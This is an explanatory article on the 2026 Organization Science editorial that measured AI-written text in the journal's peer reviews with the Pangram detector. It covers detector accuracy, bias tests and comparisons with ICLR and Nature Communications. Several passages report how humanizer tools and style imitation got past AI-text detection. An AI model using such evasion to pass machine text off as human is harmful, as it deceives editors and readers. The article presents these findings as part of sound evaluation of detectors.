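# AI-written peer reviews at the journal Organization Science

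## The journal, its review process and the April 2026 analysis

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI-generated text has spread through peer reviews at *Organization Science*, a leading journal of management research. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found at least some AI-generated text in more than 30% of recent reviews, up from almost none. Reviews with more of it were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data.

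*More Versus Better* is an editorial published online on 27 April 2026. Its four authors all hold editorial posts at the journal, so they had access to the papers that editors turned away and the confidential reviews of those that went further, which outsiders rarely see. Studies of AI text in published articles cover only work that survived selection and revision. Gartenberg and colleagues believe that theirs is the first journal to report the early effects of AI on its own review process.

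### What peer review is for

Peer review is the practice of asking specialists to judge research before a journal publishes it. These reviewers, or referees, advise the editor on whether to accept the paper and tell its authors what is weak and how to fix it. *Nature* began requiring outside review of every article only in 1973, and *The Lancet* followed in 1976. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the system as a social contract in which anonymous volunteers donate their expertise and, in return, can trust that their judgments will shape what counts as legitimate science.

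*Organization Science* is one of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank business schools, and many schools count articles in such journals when they decide on tenure and promotion. The journal's acceptance rate in 2024 was about 8%, according to its *A Midsummer Night's Dream Report*.

The journal publishes research on organizations of every kind, by authors from psychology, sociology, economics, political science and several other fields. Organization Science's *Editorial Statement* lists the contributions the editors look for, including new theory, new data, better methods and new settings. The editors consider theoretical novelty "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a paper to matter. A reviewer who focuses mainly on theory therefore covers only part of what they look for, which is one reason they took the shift in topics seriously.

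### One paper's path through the journal

Suppose two sociologists submit a study of how hospital teams divide their work. They upload it, with their names removed, to ScholarOne, the journal's online submission system. A managing editor at INFORMS, the association of operations researchers that publishes the journal, checks it for plagiarism and other obvious problems.

The paper then goes to a deputy editor, a generalist within a broad subfield, who decides whether it deserves a review and which senior editor should handle it. The senior editor, who knows the subject better, decides whether to send the paper to reviewers or reject it. A rejection at either stage, before reviewers see the paper, is called a desk rejection.

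If the hospital study is sent out for review, at least two reviewers read it. According to Organization Science's *Submission Guidelines*, the authors may nominate up to three people, and the journal tries to use one of them. The process is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Each reviewer writes comments and recommends a decision. Reviewers submit their comments either as text in a box on the ScholarOne site or as an uploaded PDF, and the format later determined which reviews the editors could analyse.

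After reading the paper and the reviews, the senior editor decides whether to accept the paper, reject it, or ask for a revision. The reviewers advise the editor, who does not have to follow their recommendations even when they all agree. In 2024, decisions on papers that were not desk-rejected took 72 days on average, according to Organization Science (2025). Authors invited to revise have six months to resubmit.

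Deputy editors, senior editors and reviewers do all this without pay, alongside their university jobs, and bad papers and unhelpful reviews add to that work.

### The four authors and their interests

Four editors make up the journal's AI Task Force. Sharique Hasan of Duke University, a deputy editor, chairs it. The other members are editor-in-chief Lamar Pierce of Washington University in St. Louis and senior editors Claudine Gartenberg of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania and Alex Murray of the University of Oregon. The Lundquist College of Business reports in *The AI Deluge Upending Academia* that, by Murray's account, the project began at a Hong Kong gathering at which editors found it hard to put into words what was wrong with the "weightless" papers they had begun to receive.

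In Organization Science's *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), Pierce wrote of producing a full paper in a month. The publication record lists 2 April 2026 as the date the editorial was received, revised and accepted, so it did not go through the long anonymous review that the hospital study would face. Nearly all the colleagues who commented on drafts asked whether the readability formulas capture the quality of writing, and the editors left part of that question open.

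In *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, Pierce called the four authors "avid users of AI", and the editorial discloses in detail how they used it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped write the scripts that merged the data and computed the readability scores, and the code for the statistical analysis. The authors say they reviewed all of the code. They used the Claude chatbot to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing, and Grammarly for light copyediting.

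Pangram, whose software scores texts for signs of AI writing, has a stake in the subject and gave the editors research credits and technical help. Wharton and Duke's business school provided funding. Pierce also has a commercial tie to AI. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) lists Pierce as chief science officer of Agency 150, an "AI-native advisory platform". These interests do not all favor the same result, since Pangram gains if its detector looks useful, while heavy users of AI have little to gain from showing that AI makes reviews worse.

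The authors' position at the journal probably matters more than either tie. They are assessing a process they run, and one of their conclusions is that editors like themselves have so far kept weak AI-written work out of print. Confidentiality rules also let them publish only aggregate results, so outsiders cannot check their findings by rescoring the reviews.

### The data and the baseline

The data cover January 2021 to February 2026 and include 6,957 first submissions by 11,887 authors and 10,389 text-entered reviews by 2,519 reviewers, or about four reviews per reviewer. The editors scored mainly the abstract of each submission and the whole text of each review. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* reports AI scores for 6,737 submissions, slightly fewer than the full set.

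The editors analyzed only reviews entered as text, which make up 79% of the total. They left out the other 21%, roughly 2,800 reviews, because these arrived as PDFs. A complete analysis of papers and reviews would need nearly 20,000 PDFs, which ScholarOne does not allow users to download automatically, and processing them would have cost another $10,000. The omission could affect the estimated share of AI text. Reviewers who draft in a chatbot window may tend to paste the result into the text box, in which case AI text would be rarer among the PDFs and the true overall share would be lower than the published one. This is a guess, and AI text could instead be more common among the PDFs, which would make the true share higher.

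The months before ChatGPT serve as the baseline, which Gartenberg and colleagues call a "placebo" period. Hardly anyone was writing reviews with a language model in 2021, so a high AI score from that year is almost certainly a false alarm, and the number of such scores indicates how noisy the detector is. The same months also provide a baseline for the topics that reviewers raise. For readability, the editors could go back to 2013 because measuring it doesn't require a detector.

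A baseline of this kind can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Pierce's term as editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* began on 1 January 2023 (Miller, *Lamar Pierce named editor-in-chief of Organization Science*, 2022), about a month after ChatGPT came out, so the whole baseline falls under a previous editor. That January the journal also streamlined its review process and moved some decision power away from the editor-in-chief, according to its October 2023 newsletter. Neither change is a plausible cause of machine-written prose in reviews, but they could have altered who submitted papers, who reviewed them and what editors asked reviewers to look for. A simple before-and-after difference in readability or topic therefore deserves more caution than the rise in AI scores.

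### The rise in submissions

The editorial's most widely reported figure is the growth in paper submissions, which were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the 23 months from January 2022 to November 2023. The increase during the COVID-19 pandemic had been 20%. After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions with an AI score below 15% fell, and the number with higher scores rose by enough to account for both that fall and the 42% increase. This does not by itself show that AI caused the growth, because an author who would have submitted a paper anyway, and who now drafts the abstract with a chatbot, moves from the first group to the second without adding to the total. Still, it is hard to attribute the increase to organic growth of the field alone when the number of papers with little or no AI text fell.

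Gartenberg and colleagues label the first window "before ChatGPT", but twelve of its 23 months fall after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The dates may be a misprint. A window from January 2021 to November 2022 would also last 23 months and would fit the label, though it fits less well with the editors' remark that the window came after the peak of COVID-19. If the printed dates are right, the 42% probably understates the rise from a true pre-ChatGPT level, because submissions had already begun to climb during the first window. Either way, it is safest to treat the figure as a comparison between the two printed windows. The journal separately reported a 22% increase in first submissions for 2024 alone, so the direction of the change is not in doubt.

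The extra papers increase the demand for reviewers, since each one that passes the editors' screening needs at least two volunteers to read it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that this strain may partly explain why so many reviewers turned to AI, but they did not test the idea.

### Standard deviations and fixed effects

Most of the editorial's results on reviews depend on two statistical tools. The first is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If a journal's reviews average 1,000 words with an SD of 300, a review of 1,300 words is 1 SD longer than average and one of 400 words is 2 SD shorter. When numbers follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within 1 SD of the average.

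Expressing changes in standard deviations (SD) makes different measures comparable. Readability is scored in points and topic share in percentages, but a shift of half an SD in either is the same size relative to the ordinary variation among texts. The editors found, for example, that the readability of submitted abstracts was 1.28 SD lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. On a bell curve, a text 1.28 SD below the average is harder to read than about 90% of the others.

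Fixed effects address a different problem, which is that AI-written and human-written reviews may cover different kinds of papers. In a hypothetical example, paper A is a statistical study with two human-written reviews and one AI-written review. Words about data make up 40% of the counted keywords in each human-written review and 35% in the AI-written one. Paper B is a theoretical essay with one human-written review, at 10%, and two AI-written reviews, at 5% each. Across both papers, the human-written reviews average 30% and the AI-written ones 15%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Within each paper, the gap is only 5 points. The rest arises because more of the AI-written reviews were of the essay, which gave reviewers less data to discuss.

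A regression with manuscript fixed effects compares reviews of the same paper, and would give the 5 points. Reviewer fixed effects compare a reviewer's more AI-heavy reviews with the same person's other reviews, so that someone who always writes dense prose or always asks about theory does not distort the result. Gartenberg and colleagues use both together when they compare the readability and topics of reviews. The manuscript fixed effects also remove much of the concern about the change of editor, since reviews of the same first submission normally date from the same few months.

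The estimates rest on a smaller set of reviews because this method needs comparisons, which are not possible for a paper with only one text-entered review or a reviewer who appears only once. Fixed effects also remove only differences that stay constant within a group. If a reviewer uses AI in busy weeks and writes carefully in quiet ones, the AI-written reviews may be worse partly because of haste, but the regression will count the whole difference as an effect of AI.

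## How the reviews were scored for AI text

The editors ran Pangram 3.1, a commercial AI-text detector released in January 2026, on the full text of all 10,389 text-entered reviews. It gives each text an AI score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated).

### How Pangram scores a review

Pangram 3.1 has the same basic design as the language model behind a chatbot, but its makers trained it to classify text rather than produce it. The detector's model card, *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), lists essays, reviews, news articles and scientific papers among the human texts used in training. For the AI texts, the company had language models write a counterpart to each human text.

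The training set also includes human texts that AI has edited. For *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had three chatbots edit human texts under 303 instructions, such as "Make it more descriptive", and scored how far each edited version had moved from the original. The score is 1 minus the similarity of the two texts, so an untouched text gets 0 and heavier editing brings the score closer to 1. Three people with long experience of AI writing compared pairs of edited texts, and their judgments agreed moderately well with the scores. The detector learns to predict the score from the edited version alone, since a teacher or journal editor rarely has the earlier draft.

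The EditLens method scores a text by estimating the probability that it belongs to each of several levels of AI involvement, then averaging the levels' values, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, the score is 0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.8. The best EditLens models used four levels.

Pangram also weights errors so that a false positive (human text flagged as AI) is five times less likely than a false negative (AI text passed as human). Doubtful texts therefore tend to be classified as human, and a count of AI reviews is more likely to be too low than too high, at least for text that is wholly human or wholly AI.

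According to Gartenberg and colleagues, Pangram splits longer texts into windows of about 400 words and scores each one separately. The editors then average the scores, giving longer windows more weight. They describe this rule for manuscripts, but most reviews are also too long for one window.

A review of 1,120 words, roughly the typical length at the journal, might have windows of 400, 400 and 320 words that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its AI score is the average weighted by length, (400 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.9 + 320 × 0.1) / 1,120 = 752 / 1,120, or about 0.67. The reviewer may have pasted in 800 words from a chatbot and typed the rest. But a reviewer who wrote all 1,120 words and then had a chatbot rework them could get the same average, with every window scoring about 0.67, so the average does not distinguish the two cases.

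### The four AI bands

The editors sort the scores into four bands, which they defined for abstracts and then applied to reviews.

| AI score | The editors' interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | Little or no AI writing |
| 15–30% | Collaboration in which the human keeps the main creative role |
| 30–70% | AI has substantially more control |
| 70% or more | Primarily AI-generated |

Gartenberg and colleagues call these thresholds "judgment calls" and report that other groupings produce similar findings. Their editorial, which they wrote with some help from AI, scored 8.8%. The 1,120-word review above falls in the 30–70% band, but if its last window had scored 0.2 instead of 0.1, its average would have been 0.70 and it would have counted as heavily AI-written.

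The top band is also broader than its description suggests, because a heavily AI-written review could have started as the reviewer's own draft. To illustrate version 3.0 of the detector, Pangram had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. Cleaning it up for a literary journal produced a score of 0.52, which Pangram labelled lightly edited. Making the language "more vibrant" produced 0.79, or moderately edited, and rewriting it in Ishiguro's style produced 0.89, or fully AI. In the editors' scheme, the first version belongs in the 30–70% band and the other two in the top band. Version 3.1 is somewhat less sensitive to light editing, so its scores may differ.

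Another journal could not simply copy the cut-offs, because *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, May 2026) announced a rescaled score. On the new scale, scores up to 0.25 mean human text and scores of 0.75 or higher mean AI text.

### Accuracy on unedited text

The editors cite Pangram's own figure of 99.84% accuracy on human-written text. It matches a result that Pangram published for human-written essays when it introduced its graded scores. Pangram labeled nearly all of the remaining 0.16% as lightly AI-assisted, and it labeled 0.0064% of all the essays, about 1 in 15,000, as fully AI-generated.

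The editors' independent evidence comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. The economists had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to each passage, then varied the score at which a text counts as AI.

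The editorial reports a resulting false-positive rate below 0.1%. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages at the loosest cut-off, 0.05% at a stricter one, and none at cut-offs of 0.5 or above. It missed 0.45% to 3.8% of the AI passages, depending on the cut-off and the model that wrote them.

If humans had written all 10,389 reviews, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms, and Pangram's 0.16% would produce about 17. At Pangram's rates, only about two of those 17 would be labeled moderately assisted or fully AI-generated. Errors on this scale cannot explain the AI text found in more than 30% of recent reviews. The detector would also miss roughly 5 to 38 of every 1,000 fully AI-written reviews.

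The Chicago test is limited as evidence about *Organization Science* because it contained no peer reviews and used an older version of Pangram. Thai and colleagues observed that this version's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The test is good evidence that Pangram can separate human from AI text, but it does not show that a score of 0.4 means what the editors take it to mean.

Emi and colleagues report error rates for twelve kinds of human writing, including 0.03% for academic writing and 3.5% for poetry, but not for peer reviews. This omission matters because many reviews are numbered lists of comments, and they warn that bullet-point lists are more prone to false positives than ordinary prose.

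Later tests fill much of this gap. Pangram ran version 3.0 on 2022 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Those rates would produce about 14 false alarms at *Organization Science*, within the range above.

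An independent test on peer reviews gave a similar result. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 human reviews written for computer-science conferences between 2013 and 2017 and had language models review the same papers. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and 98.3% of the fully AI-generated ones. The human reviews come from a public dataset that Pangram may have trained on, so the result for those reviews could be too favorable.

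The detector was also accurate on other kinds of writing. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 version on 495 passages by established authors and 297 AI passages from simple prompts, and found no errors. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. There is little doubt that the detector is accurate on text that is entirely human or entirely AI and that nobody has tried to disguise.

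### AI-edited and disguised text

Much real use of AI falls between those extremes, where the results vary far more. Saha and colleagues had language models polish the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reviews while keeping the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", the same label it gives to fully AI-generated reviews.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash refine the prose of 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram 3.2 flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015 but 64% of the refined versions. For abstracts from 2023–2025, it flagged 15% of the originals, some of which may already have contained AI text, and 80% of the refined versions.

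The gap between 3% and 64% comes at least partly from what each test counted. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and counted only reviews that Pangram labeled "AI", not those it labeled mixed. Karr and colleagues asked for a more general rewrite and counted every score of 0.5 or more, including some too low for Pangram's category of fully AI text. The editors' bands are closer to Karr and colleagues' approach, since a score of 0.5 puts a review in the 30–70% band. That band, and to a lesser extent the one above it, therefore probably includes reviews from reviewers who did the thinking and left the wording to a chatbot.

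Small differences in how a reviewer uses the chatbot can also change Pangram's label. Saha and colleagues found that the model may add new points when a reviewer uploads the paper along with the draft, or forgets to say that the content must stay the same. Pangram labels such reviews "AI" significantly more often, which is partly justified because any added points came from the model. Simple corrections like Grammarly's did not cause the same problem.

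Detection of disguised AI text depends heavily on how the text was disguised. Programs called humanizers rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages that Jabarian and Imas ran through the humanizer StealthGPT. In a test by Saha and colleagues, it labeled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as AI or mixed. But when Karr and colleagues used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites still scored 0.5 or more.

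A reviewer may be able to hide AI text from Pangram without special software. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall and 25% of those in scientific writing. Reviewers at *Organization Science* probably had little reason to disguise AI text before the editors published their analysis, but any disguised reviews that Pangram missed would make the reported share of AI text too low.

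### The test for bias against non-native English writers

Earlier research suggested that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native speakers. If Pangram did this, a change in who writes for the journal could look like a rise in AI use. The editors tested for this bias in the appendix to their editorial by comparing submissions whose authors all worked at institutions in countries where English is not the native language against all other submissions.

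A biased detector would have given the first group higher scores even before ChatGPT's release. In 2,022 submissions from the baseline months before the release, Gartenberg and colleagues found a difference between the groups of −0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a standard error of 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the release, the gap widened by 0.063. Greater use of AI is therefore a more plausible explanation than detector bias.

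But the editors ran this test on submissions, and the appendix contains no equivalent for reviews. Authors spend months on an abstract, often with co-authors or a copyeditor, while a reviewer usually writes alone and in less time. Signs that someone is writing in a second language may therefore be more noticeable in a review. The editors also acknowledge that an institution's location is only a rough guide to its researchers' first language. They could repeat the test on reviews from 2021 and 2022.

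Pangram's own results suggest that any bias is small. Emi and colleagues report no false positives in 91 essays by non-native writers and one (0.17%) in 600 pieces of academic writing that had gone through Google Translate. Pangram 3.3 later reduced false positives on non-native English, so earlier versions must have produced some.

None of this covers people who write in their own language and have a chatbot translate. One ICLR reviewer who drafted in Chinese and used GPT for the English reported that Pangram had labelled two of the reviews heavily edited, two moderately edited and one lightly edited. The reviewer was not surprised. AI had produced the English wording, but the opinions were the reviewer's own.

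### AI-worded and AI-judged reviews

An AI score measures the wording of a review. It does not show whether the reviewer read the paper, or whether the criticisms came from the reviewer or a chatbot. The economist Joshua Gans suspects that AI largely wrote about half the reviews of papers he submitted in one year. He points out that detectors also flag reviewers who took their own notes and had AI turn them into a report, and he sees nothing wrong with that, since reviewers work without pay. Editors want judgment from a referee beyond what they could get from AI, and a detector does not measure that judgment.

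Gartenberg and colleagues say that Pangram cannot detect AI use in tasks other than writing. Suppose one reviewer spends a day on the hospital study from the previous section, writes two pages of notes and asks a chatbot to turn them into a report. Another uploads the paper, asks the chatbot for its three main weaknesses and rewrites them in their own words. The first review would probably get a high AI score and the second a score near zero, although the second reviewer contributed almost no judgment.

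A later experiment supports the second half of this example. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on texts whose ideas and prose each came from either a person or a model. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Pangram 4.1 classed 96% of the texts as human, which was correct for the prose. One of the researchers works at Pangram.

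Researchers have begun to build tools that analyze a text's ideas as well as its style. *Sem-Detect* (2026) does this for peer reviews. AI-generated reviews of the same paper tend to make the same claims, while human reviews overlap less, even after a language model has refined their wording. The method uses this difference and wrongly classed fewer than 3.5% of AI-refined human reviews as AI-generated.

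A more general detector, *IdeaLens* (2026), classifies whether the ideas in a long text came from a person or a model, with 87% accuracy in the tests by Desai and colleagues. It is less accurate on texts of mixed authorship, and it labels the ideas either "human" or "AI" even when they came from both. Some general-purpose models now do better. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97% across the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. But Gemini 4 Argon detected AI ideas in human prose only 30% of the time.

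The editors had none of these results when they published in April 2026. It is not yet known how many of the journal's high-scoring reviews contain a reviewer's own judgment, but methods like these could show it.

### Why the editors report only aggregates

Gartenberg and colleagues report trends across thousands of texts and make no claims about individual reviews, because no detector is fully reliable on a single text. Ten false alarms among 10,389 reviews would change the overall share by about 0.1 percentage points, but each one could lead to an unfair accusation against a volunteer reviewer. Saha and colleagues calculate that even a 0.1% error rate could produce 75 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS, an AI conference that received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025.

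Aggregation works well against scattered errors of this kind. It does not help if the detector systematically gives high scores to reviews that AI has only polished, because those errors all raise the estimate. Saha and colleagues therefore urge caution about published estimates of AI use in peer review, including Pangram's claim that AI fully generated 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026. The editors' baseline shows how Pangram scores human prose, but it does not solve this problem. Reviewers in 2021 were not yet polishing their reviews with chatbots, so the baseline contains almost no such reviews.

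The other reason is INFORMS's confidentiality rules. To comply with them, Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them and did not train its general model on them. Removing names would no longer make the reviews safe to release. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it correctly identified the reviewer from the text alone for 55% of them.

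## How many reviews contain AI text

By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* contained some AI-generated text, up from almost none before ChatGPT. Most of these reviews had AI scores below 70%. Heavily AI-written reviews, which score 70% or more, make up about 2% of all the reviews the editors analyzed, though their share has grown.

### The rise since 2022

Gartenberg and colleagues sorted the text-entered reviews into the four AI bands and plotted each band's share from 2021 to early 2026. The share of over 30% that they report presumably combines the three upper bands, which would cover every review with an AI score of 15% or more. Reviewers have taken up AI more slowly than authors. By February 2026, more than half of new submissions contained some AI text.

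Each paper has at least two reviewers, so the share of papers that receive a review with AI text is higher than the 30% of reviews that contain it. If reviewers decide independently whether to use AI, the chance of getting at least one such review is 51% for a paper with two reviewers (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51) and about 66% for a paper with three.

The editors followed the editorial with three essays on Substack. The second, dated 30 April 2026, gave a higher share of "nearly 40%", according to Scalene (2026), a newsletter on AI and peer review. About two weeks after the editorial came out, Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III* went back to "over 30%".

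The two figures are compatible and may cover different periods. The journal received an average of about 170 text-entered reviews a month, few enough that a true share of 35% would produce monthly figures from about 28% to 42% by chance alone. A figure from one high month could therefore be close to 40% while the average for the surrounding months was nearer 30%. "Over 30%" is the safer figure, since the editors used it in both the editorial and their last essay.

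The 15% cut-off probably flags some human-written reviews as containing AI text. The editors do not give a baseline percentage for reviews, but the tables in Gartenberg and colleagues' editorial and its appendix can be used to calculate one for abstracts. Of the 2,022 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, about 5% scored 15% or more, nearly all of them between 15% and 30%. That rate is far above the error rates in published tests of the detector, probably because abstracts are short and 15% is a low cut-off.

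Reviews are longer, so averaging over several windows of text should make their scores less noisy. Even if 5% of human-written reviews scored above the threshold, an observed share of 30% would mean that about 26% of reviews contained AI text.

Among reviews, the 30–70% band grew fastest. Gartenberg and colleagues write that their "experiments" suggest AI was used substantially in writing these reviews, but the editorial does not describe those experiments. They are probably the tests in the second Substack essay, which, according to Scalene, examined reviews written entirely by AI, AI-written reviews edited by a person, and human-written reviews edited by AI.

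Because AI scores measure only wording, the growth of the 30–70% band does not show how many reviewers are letting AI choose their criticisms.

### The number of heavily AI-written reviews

The editors give inconsistent numbers for how many reviews scored 70% or more. In their editorial, Gartenberg and colleagues compare the topics of these reviews with those of reviews that scored 0%. Because the second group was much larger, they repeated the comparison with a random sample of it that was the same size as the first group. They give that size as 118, but the appendix figure they cite compares 188 heavily AI-written reviews with a random sample of 188 others.

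The number 118 is probably a misprint for 188. The two differ by one digit, and the appendix gives 188 in both the caption and the legend. Of the 10,389 text-entered reviews, 188 would be 1.8% and 118 would be 1.1%.

The true number may be slightly higher than 188, because the figure can show only reviews that contain at least one of the editors' topic keywords. In the editorial's regressions, about 5% fewer reviews have topic shares than have readability scores, which suggests that a small number contain no keywords.

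The 1.8% share over five years understates the recent level, since almost all of these reviews must date from after ChatGPT's release. The editors do not give a yearly breakdown, but if reviews arrived at a steady rate, about 6,500 came after the release, and these 188 are just under 3% of them. Even if all 188 had arrived in the last 14 months of the data, they would be only about 8% of the reviews from those months. The share in early 2026 was therefore probably in the single digits.

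Heavy use of AI is much more common in submissions than in reviews. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, 7.0% of abstracts since 2021 scored 70% or more, about four times the share among reviews. Among abstracts submitted after ChatGPT's release, 10% did (473 of 4,715).

### News reports on the 70% band

Gartenberg and colleagues call the rise of the 70% band among submissions "the most striking trend". That band also grew among reviews, but more slowly than the 30–70% band. Some news coverage made it easy to confuse the trend in submissions with the one in reviews.

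Rediff's *AI Impact*, published on 6 May 2026, used the phrase "the most striking" to describe a rise in "reports" that were at least 70% AI text. In peer review, a report usually means a referee's review, and the editorial uses the word that way. Rediff's sentence begins with submissions, so its writer probably meant papers, but a reader who knows the term's usual meaning could easily conclude that reviews written mostly by AI were the main trend. The article also says AI use in submissions rose by 42%, but that figure is the growth in the number of submissions.

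Among other outlets, AcademicJobs correctly reported a sharp rise in "papers" with more than 70% AI content. A picture caption in The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* was less specific, describing AI-written papers and reviews together as "rising fast". Scalene quoted the editors' second essay, including its description of reviews above 70% as a "smaller but growing tail".

The editorial may have contributed to the confusion. In the introduction, Gartenberg and colleagues attribute the falling quality of reviews to "an increase in heavily AI-generated reviews". Someone who read only the introduction would expect such reviews to be common. Only the later sections show that the middle band had grown faster.

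### Whether AI-written papers attract AI-written reviews

AI text has become more common in papers and reviews at the same time, and the two trends could be connected. Reviewers might, for instance, feel less obliged to write their own comments on a paper that seems machine-written. Gartenberg and colleagues tested for a link across 3,470 papers sent out for review by comparing each paper's AI score with the average AI score of its reviews.

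Without any controls, a paper with an AI score of 1 received reviews whose average score was 0.176 higher than those of a paper with a score of 0. This difference fell to 0.038 when the editors compared only papers from the same quarter of the same year and accounted for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the native language. It fell to 0.032 when they also compared only papers handled by the same editors.

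About four-fifths of the original link therefore disappears, probably because of timing. If nobody used AI in 2021 but many authors and reviewers did by 2025, a comparison across both years would link high-scoring papers with high-scoring reviews, because both would come mostly from 2025. This would happen even if no reviewer paid attention to whether the paper contained AI text. Comparing papers from the same quarter removes this effect.

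With all the controls, the remaining link is small but unlikely to be chance for the average of a paper's reviews. A paper with an AI score of 0.8 would receive reviews that scored only about 0.03 higher on average than those of a paper with no AI text. For each paper's highest-scoring review, the estimate is 0.041 with a standard error of 0.029, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Some reviewers may be responding to AI text in the paper, but other explanations are just as plausible. Reviewers may use AI heavily in research areas where authors do, since both come from the same community. Comparing papers with the same senior editor removes only part of this effect, because senior editors specialize but each still handles a range of subjects.

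The test also includes few papers with very high scores, because editors desk-rejected about 70% of submissions in the top band and only 144 reached reviewers. The results are good evidence that AI-written papers were not the main cause of the spread of AI-written reviews, but weaker evidence about how reviewers react when a paper is obviously machine-written.

In the same regressions, with all the controls, the reviews of a paper with no AI text of its own had a lowest AI score of about 0.02 and a highest of about 0.13, on average over the five years. Most papers therefore had at least one review with little or no AI writing.

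### Counts at other journals and conferences

Most of the evidence from outside *Organization Science* comes from computer-science conferences, and the earliest estimates date from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. Saha and colleagues note that this estimate covers changes beyond simple improvements to the writing.

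The method estimates the proportions of expert-written and AI-generated text that best fit the words in the whole collection of reviews, without classifying individual reviews. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a set of reviews, the best estimate is that AI wrote 10% of those sentences, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The actual model combines the evidence from many words.

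At that stage, AI text seemed to appear mainly in computer-science reviews. Shen and Wang (2026) report in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* that Liang and colleagues found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews at the Nature group of journals. Shen and Wang's own study suggests that AI text later spread to journals. They trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and on AI reviews they generated with DeepSeek Reasoner, then ran it on reviews from later years. The table shows the share it classed as AI-generated at ICLR and at the journal *Nature Communications*.

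| Year | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% (2 of 1,937) | 0% (0 of 348) |
| 2023 | 0% (0 of 1,887) | 0.3% (1 of 287) |
| 2024 | 7.3% (133 of 1,818) | 1.7% (8 of 460) |
| 2025 | 20.0% (392 of 1,961) | 12.3% (50 of 406) |

The near-zero results for 2022 show that the classifier rarely labels human reviews as AI-written. The number of AI reviews it misses is less certain, because it was trained on the output of one model and one style of prompt, while reviewers use many. Shen and Wang also had it sort every review into one of two classes, so reviews that mix human and AI writing may count as human. They think their figures probably underestimate AI-assisted reviewing.

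At *Nature Communications*, the largest increase came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Shen and Wang suggest that OpenAI's release of GPT-4o to free users in May 2024 could partly explain it. The sample is small, so the 12.3% figure for 2025 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The count for ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram itself. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement, which includes light editing. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models for spelling and grammar, but a fully AI-generated review could violate its code of ethics.

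Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, which Pangram sells. However, ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can rescore them. Shen and Wang's independent classifier gave a similar figure, but apparently for the previous year's conference, so it supports the general scale of the problem more than the exact percentage.

The ICLR count is the closest comparison in method because the editors used a later version of the same detector. Over half of ICLR reviews showed some AI text, compared with over 30% at *Organization Science*. At ICLR, 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated, while a single-digit share at *Organization Science* fell in the 70% band. The gap in heavy use may be even wider, because the 70% band can include human drafts that AI has rewritten. Machine-learning researchers probably took up chatbots earlier than management researchers did.

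*Nature Communications* may be a better guide to what journals can expect. Its 12% is also higher than the likely share of heavily AI-written reviews at *Organization Science*, but the two detectors have different cutoffs for what counts as AI-written, so the real gap between the journals could be smaller.

### What reviewers report in surveys

Surveys give higher figures than detectors. Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics, covered by *Nature* in 2026, in which more than half said they had used AI tools while reviewing papers.

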